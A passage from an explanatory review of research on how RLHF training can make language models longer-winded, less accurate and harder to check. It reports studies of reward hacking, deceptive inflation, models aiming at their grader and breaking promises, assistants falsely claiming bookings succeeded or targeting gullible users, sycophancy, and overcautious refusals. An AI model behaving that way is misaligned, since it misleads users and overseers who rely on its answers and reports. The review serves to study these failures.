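where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. This reward is highest at the target and contains no information about the question or the quality of the answer. As a further comparison, they had the SFT model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. The table shows how often each kind of answer beat an ordinary answer from the SFT model:

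| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models. However, a set of OpenAI models standing in for people made these choices. Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length, so the table doesn't show that people would have been equally pleased.

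But the judges can't simply have picked the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. Policies rewarded only for length wrote answers averaging 118 tokens, which won 56% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains this, because it discourages repetition and other nonsense, so the policy reaches the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53%, although the answers grew to 167 tokens.

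A policy rewarded only for length may therefore learn to write fuller descriptions that a judge prefers. The experiment shows that a reward model may contribute little beyond length, but nobody checked whether the fuller descriptions were true.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the worked example, all the damage comes from errors that raters don't notice. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their imaginary raters know what they want and judge sensibly, but they see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from the log. The agent can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a person who sees no errors has to guess whether none occurred or they were hidden.

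Let G be the true value of what the agent did. The rater considers everything that could have produced what they saw, weighs each possibility by how likely it seems, and takes the average value. Call this apparent value G_obs. With unlimited data, ordinary RLHF learns to reward G_obs, not G. For any policy, the two are related by

average G_obs − average G = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

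Now compare the policy that is truly best with the one that looks best. Unless each happens to be best on both counts, moving from the truly best to the best-looking policy must increase the gap between apparent and true value. The equation leaves only two ways to do that, and each can lead to a failure that Lang and colleagues name:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the rater overestimates the work more, so it looks better than it is.
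- **Overjustification**: the rater underestimates the work less, but at a cost to its true value, because the policy spends effort on making good work visible.

"Deceptive" here doesn't imply intent. The term covers any policy that gains apparent value by systematically giving the rater false beliefs.

The ten-claim example is a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose the true reward subtracts c for every false claim, whether or not anyone notices it. Each extra claim then lowers the true reward by 0.2v but raises the rating by 0.64v. The rating therefore overestimates each extra claim by 0.84v, which equals (1 − d)(1 − p)c, the expected penalty for the errors that raters miss. An example of overjustification is a chatbot that gives a correct one-line answer and then writes three paragraphs explaining why the reader should trust it. The explanation may rightly make the reader more confident,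 but the one line alone would have served them better.

The proof compares the policy that looks best to raters with the best possible policy, not with the model before training. RLHF can therefore make answers more accurate than before, but still less accurate than they could be. The theory also assumes that raters lack only information, whereas real raters also lack time and expertise. It therefore predicts where training goes wrong in the limit, but not whether a particular run will make a model less accurate.

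### Does accuracy fall in practice?

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted true and false claims before and after training on preferences. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. An AI judge preferred the model's answers after DPO to those it gave before DPO 72.9% of the time.

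The researchers used FActScore to check biographies of 183 people, answers to 241 general instructions that call for facts (Alpaca Fact), and answers to 141 other knowledge questions (FAVA).

| Change from SFT to DPO | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +22% | +64% | +69% |
| True claims per answer | 21.1 → 24.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 21.2 → 28.1 |
| False claims per answer | 26.8 → 35.0 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
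| Factual precision | 44.7% → 42.3% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The number of false claims per answer rose on all three sets, but precision fell on two and rose on the third. False claims made up about 70% of the net increase in claims on biographies, 47% on Alpaca Fact and 13% on FAVA. Because FActScore relies on Wikipedia, the actual number of false claims was probably lower, perhaps especially in the longer answers.

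The extra errors in the biographies apparently arose because DPO had trained the model to give detailed answers whether or not it had the facts. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the DPO model wrote a detailed answer with many wrong facts, while the SFT model wrote a relatively short answer. Both models gave detailed and mostly correct answers about the better-known actor Ji Sung.

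Lin and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the rewards used in this kind of training, which often favour longer and more detailed answers, and partly to the SFT stage, which had a larger effect. Before any fine-tuning, the model wrote biographies with 53.1% precision and 13.5 false claims when given a few examples to follow. SFT, which took place before anyone compared answers, lowered precision to 44.7% and roughly doubled the false claims. The researchers suspect that the human-written answers contained facts the model didn't know, and that imitating those answers taught it to state things it had no basis for.

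A pilot study with the smaller Llama 2 7B supports this explanation. A version of the model that could look things up wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary version (55.4% precision compared with 39.1%). The researchers then trained the ordinary version on preference pairs that always favored the biography based on lookups. Precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and false claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. The model had learned to include the kind of detail found in those biographies, but it couldn't look up the facts. When the researchers instead trained the ordinary version to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies, precision rose to 41.6%.

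The break-even calculation leaves out this problem. Even raters who caught every error could make a model less accurate if the answers they preferred were full of facts the model didn't know.

In the *FLAME* experiment, the SFT model itself scored the answers used to make the preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of human ratings. Lin and colleagues also tested Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on human ratings. Its precision was 33.2%, and it made 43.6 false claims per biography, more than any of the 70-billion-parameter models Lin and colleagues had trained. But Meta used different data at every stage, so the ratings may not be the cause.

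#### Tasks where raters can check

InstructGPT seems to be a counterexample, since it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models trained with PPO gave truthful and informative answers slightly but significantly more often than GPT-3. The smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When prompted to say "I have no comment" if unsure, the PPO models tended to decline to answer where GPT-3 gave a confident falsehood.

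But a comparison with GPT-3 can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of SFT. One of the paper's charts compares models after SFT with models after the final stage, but it is weak evidence either way because it combines models of all sizes and the text gives no figures for the comparison. Some readers infer from it that the final stage made models invent more.

The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. When a rater has the source text, a made-up detail is relatively easy to catch, so d is high and, by the break-even calculation, training should discourage invention. A rater judging a biography of a little-known actress has nothing to compare it with, so d is lower.

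Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the user could check nothing at the time. In their simulated shop, an AI assistant could see the features of three products, while the user could see only the prices. The user asked about a feature such as 8K resolution. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They then recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF training for immediate user satisfaction:

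| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the share of answers that got the highest satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. The training had not made the model much worse at telling what was true. When the researchers gave it multiple-choice questions about the products, the probabilities it assigned still reflected what it had seen, but its statements to users matched those probabilities much less closely than before. Each true but misleading statement was also associated with a larger loss for the buyer than before RLHF.

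This corresponds to d = 0 in the calculation, where a pleasing claim always raises the expected rating, however unlikely it is to be true. But the effect was much smaller outside the shop, where the frequency of unsupported claims rose by about 9% on a broader set of 2,400 consultations, compared with 56% in the shop. Liang and colleagues studied small models trained on a task with an unusually strong incentive to say yes, and they mainly measured what the assistant claimed, not how long its answers were. The study shows that ratings can teach a model to state things it has the information to reject, but not how often this happens in ordinary chat.

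None of these experiments establishes that RLHF normally lowers accuracy, and in a 2026 run without a length penalty, accuracy stayed about the same. The evidence that RLHF increases the number of false claims per answer is stronger.

### Length that comes from the training algorithm

Answers can also grow longer for a reason that has nothing to do with raters. Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), usually with automatic checks as the reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average:

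Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. The original version of the algorithm gives each token its answer's A divided by the answer's length in tokens.

Suppose two wrong answers both have A = −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. Training discourages the long wrong answer less strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because each token of a short correct answer gets a larger reward.

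*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may partly explain why answers grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experiments support the argument. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers. The paper notes that people often take such growth as a sign that a model is learning to reason, although much of it comes from wrong answers.

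Dividing by the standard deviation can have a similar effect. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that answer length grew faster with this division than without it. The growth also occurred when the model was trained only on the negative values, but not when it was trained only on the positive ones.

Removing the division by length may not be enough to stop answers from growing. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter reasoning model, reports that answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already got right at the first attempt. It attributes this to a loss that counts every token equally, which gives long answers more weight. Doubling the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but raised the reward only slightly. These results show that answers can grow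 even when the questions don't get harder, but they don't show which part of the algorithm is responsible.

Long answers from a current model are therefore not, on their own, evidence that raters preferred them. The two causes may also have overlapped in earlier experiments. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found a similar length bias in common open-source versions of PPO, including the library that Singhal and colleagues used. That bias could have contributed to the growth they measured, but is unlikely to explain all of it. When they trained on Stack with a reward model built from length-balanced data, answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148. If the algorithm had been the main cause, changing the reward model should not have reversed the trend.

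### Whether models aim at the grader

None of these explanations requires the model to represent its rater. A capable model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. It is hard to tell which has happened, because either way the model's answers score well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model has learned about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who want single ones. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The measurement is

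gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers single quotes

A positive gap means that the model's behavior fits what the grader wants better than what the developer wants. The documents have to put the two in conflict because, if they mentioned only the grader, a model optimized to please its developers might act as if the developers wanted the same thing as the grader.

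The researchers applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The gaps between those three changed much less. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

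They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

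The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. In one published example, the late snapshot made the promise and broke it after its reasoning included the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?" The researchers chose that example deliberately, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

This is fairly strong evidence that the late snapshot's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader. Flaws in the documents could bias the size of any single gap, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew between snapshots fine-tuned on the same documents. But Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. They also note that a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training while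 relying on simple habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat. Their results don't show that chat models write long answers because they have reasoned that raters like long answers.

The distinction would matter for testing. A model with a trained habit of padding should pad in much the same way for every reader, but one that tries to get high ratings from its grader could write short, careful answers whenever a question looked like a test of brevity or accuracy, and long ones elsewhere. Standard tests would then underestimate the problem.

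## Whether training makes errors harder for people to catch

Raters miss errors even when nobody has trained a model to please them. Training on their ratings could make this worse by teaching the model to write errors that are harder to notice. The break-even calculation doesn't account for this because it holds d, the share of errors that raters notice, fixed. If d falls as a model becomes more convincing, the average reward for a false claim rises each time developers collect new ratings.

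The best-known attempt to measure this with people is a study by Wen and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its results were striking, but a later look at its code raised serious doubts about what caused them.

### Judging the same model before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF and compared how often the people judged wrongly. Earlier researchers had mostly studied models deliberately prompted or trained to deceive. This study tested whether ordinary training would also produce a model that misleads people, without anyone intending it.

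In one task, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. Each problem had 34 official tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

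The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 2 7B for the stories and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. They then trained them with PPO in three settings, each with its own reward:

- **Stories, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories.
- **Stories, Arena reward.** A reward model learned from votes in Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise.

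The programming reward imitated how the evaluators tested programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

The evaluators were better prepared than most crowdworkers. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers started with 45 people for the arguments and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for example by agreeing with everything the model wrote. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They earned $9 for a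 correct and fully confident verdict on a program.

People judging arguments could consult the story but had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at 250 words a minute. People judging programs had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. For each task, the evaluators judged both models' answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them, and nobody saw the same question twice.

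### Where the extra approval went

RLHF made people approve of more answers, but it barely changed how many were correct. With the Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
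| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

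The figures for the Arena reward also show where the additional approval went. Let c be the share of all answers that are correct, a the share that are correct and approved, and b the share that are wrong and approved. Then

approval = a + b

wrong verdicts = (c − a) + b

Adding these gives c + 2b, so the change in b is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 percentage points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the increase went to wrong answers and only 0.1 points went to correct ones. The same is true of programming if correctness there did not change. With the task-specific reward, on the same assumption, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved correct answers fell by 4.8 points.

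Chance and lack of effort are unlikely explanations. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings. People used the full three minutes on the stories whichever model had written the argument, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it comes from ten people and only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049). Each false positive rate is probably based on about 100 questions or fewer, so the rates are imprecise.

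Changes this large would matter for the next round of training. After training with the task-specific reward, people rejected 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%. Suppose we treat a wrong answer like a false claim and lower d in the break-even calculation by the same amount. An extra claim that is 90% likely to be true would then raise the rating by 0.58v instead of 0.29v, and the probability of truth above which a claim raises the rating would drop from 86% to 76%. This would happen only once developers collected new ratings of the trained model's answers, because the reward model does not change during a single run.

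### How the trained models persuaded people

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the version before RLHF did it badly. Evaluators described some of its quotations as nonsense or as supporting the other answer. When asked what redirecting money to open-access journals could achieve, both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. Before RLHF, the model argued in general terms about lower costs and more submissions. After RLHF, it gave long quotations full of figures, including a gain of $25.8 million a year for Australia's economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

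The trained model also argued more consistently. Before RLHF, it sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Afterwards, it usually stuck to one answer, and the flaws in its reasoning were less obvious.

In the programming task, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried before training, but could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests after it. In one example, the evaluator rejected the program written before training, which passed 58.3% of the official tests. The program written after training passed everything the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so people found the logic hard to follow and relied on their tests instead.

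As a shortcut, evaluators also looked for code that would crash in unusual cases. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The program written by the model before training checked the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and evaluators spotted this easily. The trained model's program avoided that mistake but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote.

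The researchers then tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs with a probe of its internal numbers. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but this one did little better than chance on the RLHF model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study of invented references, warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a failure, because a probe trained on one task may not work on another, even if the model represents internally that it is making something up.

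### What the study says about length

Wen and colleagues do not report how long the answers were before and after training. They measured the complexity of the programs, but nothing comparable for the arguments. In the open-access example, the trained model's argument is about 170 words long and the one from before training is about 110, but one chosen example is weak evidence about the average.

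The study therefore doesn't show that longer answers hide errors better, though it is compatible with that idea. Quotations and statistics take up space, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. But removing contradictions can also make an argument more convincing without making it longer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare false positive rates among wrong answers of equal length, much as Singhal and colleagues did for rewards.

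The word "mislead" raises a related problem, because the starting models were small and often incoherent. Almost any training that taught them to write a coherent argument would have made all their answers more convincing, and so made the wrong ones harder to reject.

As a partial test of this, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, so that a program had to pass every official test and an answer about a story had to be the right one. Correctness rose, and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This is useful evidence for programs, because evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated, but it is weaker for stories. The reward there depended only on which answer the model chose, so training gave the model no incentive to improve its arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. The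 comparison can't show what would happen if training rewarded both correct answers and good arguments.

### The reward model that never saw the story

The main challenge to the study came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had hoped to build on it. Their post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track) describes what they found when they reran the code for the stories with the Arena reward.

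At first they got the same result. The reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time whatever the question was (A in some runs, B in others), so it can't have been using the story to choose its answers. Even before RLHF, the model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

The researchers found a possible explanation in the code, which cut each prompt to a few hundred tokens, so the model being trained received only the beginning of a 5,000-token story. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that the cut version didn't contain enough information to settle the answer in 88.6% of the training cases and 86.4% of the validation cases. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

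In most cases the policy could not produce the right answer, and the reward model could never have identified it. The policy risked no penalty for inventing quotations, because the reward model had nothing to compare them with. Chandna and colleagues consider both to be major bugs that a developer would want to fix, and point out that the original paper mentions neither.

They then changed the experiment to give both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 7B, which can't take in such long texts, with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before answering instead of choosing an answer first and defending it afterwards. Accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

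To test how much the story mattered, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the story and hid it from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which is good evidence that the missing text kept the original model from learning to answer correctly. However, accuracy no longer fell during training, so by their definition the reward hacking had already disappeared. They didn't test whether the newer model or the new prompts caused this change.

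That second finding is less informative than it sounds, because Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. A model that starts at about 50% accuracy on two-option questions has little room to fall, and the original drop was only about two points. Wen and colleagues use a wider definition, under which a run that earned higher scores for better-sounding guesses would still count as reward hacking.

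The corrected experiment restored the story and also changed the prompts. The new prompts told the policy that a checker would mark which quotations really appeared in the text, and told the reward model to distrust the others. That is a reasonable way to train a model to argue from a document, but some of the improvement may come from the checker, and raters of ordinary chat answers rarely have one.

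The most important gap is that Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would accept the 28% of answers that the trained model gets wrong. Suppose this false positive rate rose as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong, and people would wrongly accept 24% of all answers. After training, they would wrongly accept 20%. Readers would be misled less often overall, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't rule out the effect that Wen and colleagues set out to measure.

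They also examined only one of the three settings in this way. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was near the limit of their academic budget. The task-specific reward model also had no access to the story, so they see no reason why it would have avoided the problem.

In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in this task.

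### The reply, and how much of the result survives

The original researchers replied when the critique first appeared online in December 2025. Flaws in the reward were deliberate, they said, because they wanted to study the effects of weak supervision. They said they hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. They added that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may well do it. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

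The last argument is partly right, because three minutes isn't enough to read the story and real raters often approve of claims they haven't checked. But the evaluators in this study could still search the text for a suspicious quotation in that time, while the reward model couldn't check anything. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model didn't have the full story either, but they had other help, such as marks showing which quotations were genuine and, in some cases, a debate between two models. The reward model had none of this help, so it was a much weaker judge than a hurried person, and training against it probably exaggerated the effect.

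The measurements of people are still sound. Nobody has found an error in how the researchers recruited or tested the evaluators, who accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the claim that a standard training process produced those models no longer holds for the story task, because a developer who trains a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it see the document.

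The flawed set-up does resemble another common situation, in which neither the model nor the reward model has the facts. When a user asks for a biography of a little-known actress, for example, the reward may depend only on how convincing the biography sounds. The match is imperfect because a chatbot can answer "I don't know", while the story model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

The programming result is more reliable, because the faults in the code were milder and the evaluators' tests closely resembled the reward. But that reward came from two automatic tests, not from human ratings. The result shows that a model trained to pass a superficial check can also get past people who check the same way. Together, the three settings make it plausible that RLHF can make errors harder to catch when the reward model can't check the facts, but they don't give a usable estimate of the effect's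 size in commercial chat models.

### Newer human studies

Newer studies add to the evidence that people are poor at catching mistakes, but they don't compare the same model before and after training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices, so that the text they had rejected appeared as the one they had preferred. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many preference labels record a weak or passing impression, but it doesn't show that RLHF weakens people's judgement.

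In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the scores wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Training had not made these errors harder to catch, since the researchers planted them. If training mainly removes obvious mistakes, as it seems to have done with the cinema program, the remaining errors will be more like the two-point ones.

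In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* still described the work of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result. It also gave a reason to expect the same problem with references: they usually aren't checked when preferences are collected.

### Training on feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. They say this has already happened in real products, but with feedback from users instead of paid raters. Paid raters follow guidelines and usually judge answers to somebody else's question, whereas users rate answers in their own conversations. Users often give a thumbs up because an answer was pleasant or seemed to solve their problem, and may not learn until later that it was false.

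Carroll had earlier helped lead an experiment on this kind of training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to favour the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

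In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a restaurant table, and the booking system returned an error that only the assistant could see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of booking. In other scenarios, it learned to encourage drug use or to agree with extreme political views. The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

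The model could also learn which users to mislead. In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the model had notes from earlier conversations that described each user. In two test conversations, a chef who kept losing his temper at work and at home sent the same message. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find the causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and his wife. A developer who tested the model on typical users would have seen almost nothing wrong.

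Training on paid raters' choices is less likely to produce advice aimed at one vulnerable person. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Long, detailed, confident answers appeal to many different people, so the model can still learn to pad its answers for everyone.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even at 75% of the training data, although the model then did better on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage users instead. After a technical error, the assistant told a user who was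 worried about reading subtitles at a film festival how tiring subtitles can be, and never mentioned the error. That reply contains nothing clearly false, so it is harder to catch than a false claim of success.

These results show what user ratings could teach a model, but they don't measure how often that happens. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble and told the simulated users to reward it in certain cases. They had no real users and cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but that study is now weaker support than it seemed. They also didn't study the length of answers.

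### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the use of user ratings, together with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the shift stronger because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

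The case differs from the story experiment because people noticed the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The case also involved faults of tone and judgement, and OpenAI did not report that answers had become longer or contained more false statements.

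What happened before the release is closer to the rest of the evidence. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

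## Correcting the reward for length, and what it costs

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. When the fault is a known preference for length, developers can instead try to remove that preference from the reward and retrain the model. This usually shortens answers, and AI judges often rate the results favorably. Few researchers have tested whether the answers also become more accurate, and in one experiment accuracy fell.

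### Charging for every token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed price for each token:

corrected reward = R(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With a length penalty of λ = 4 points per 100 tokens, adding 100 tokens increases the reward only if it raises the score by more than 4 points. Ideally, the penalty would cancel only the length bias, but nobody knows how large that bias is, and it probably differs from question to question.

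In the break-even calculation, when raters noticed 30% of errors, the policy gained by adding any claim that was at least 72% likely to be true. A penalty of 0.7v per claim raises that threshold to 92%, the same as with raters who notice every error.

This works in that example because every claim pleases raters equally. Suppose instead that raters notice only 10% of errors, and that a plain claim is worth v and is 99% likely to be true, while a vivid one is worth 1.5v and is 80% likely to be true. With the same penalty of 12v for a noticed error, the plain claim raises the rating by 0.99v on average and the vivid one by 1.26v. Deducting v per claim for length then removes the plain claim and keeps the vivid one, which makes the answer shorter but less accurate.

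Tests of length penalties have had mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment that added a fixed length penalty to PPO training for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's preference for these models' answers still declined late in training. The remaining fault was overcautious refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage. The evidence for the refusals came from examples rather than a count.

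Another experiment added a length penalty to DPO. In one setting, the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries about 45% of the time, down from 56% without the penalty. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so some of that drop may reflect its bias toward longer text.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs instead of one. Training pushes the first output to correlate with length and the second to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the first and uses the second as the reward. The first output is meant to capture the part of people's choices that length alone explains, and the second to capture the rest, as a measure of quality.

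In the original tests, the quality output's correlation with length fell to nearly zero. Policies trained on it also scored higher than ordinary ones that wrote answers of the same length. Others who tried the method had less success. In one comparison that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the ODIN policy's answers were shorter than the ordinary policy's, at 206 tokens compared with 261, but an AI judge preferred ODIN's 28% of the time and the ordinary policy's 31%. In another, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it had started from, so the training itself may have failed.

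Discarding the length output also removes whatever was useful about length. On prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer, ODIN and data balancing both more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. A 2025 variant therefore keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the variant's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, and the variant's answers were still shorter (228 tokens compared with 261). These results come from a single training run.

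### Fitting the bias and subtracting it

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. Huang and colleagues published a method of this kind, post-hoc calibration, at ICLR 2025. It takes a collection of scored answers and estimates the typical score at each length with a local regression, which fits a separate line around each point using only answers of similar length. The lines together form a curve, f, and the correction is

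corrected reward = R(x, y) − γ · f(length of y)

With γ = 1, the correction removes the whole curve. This is quick because it doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it assumes that length is unrelated to true quality. Calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by an average of 2.93 percentage points across 33 models.

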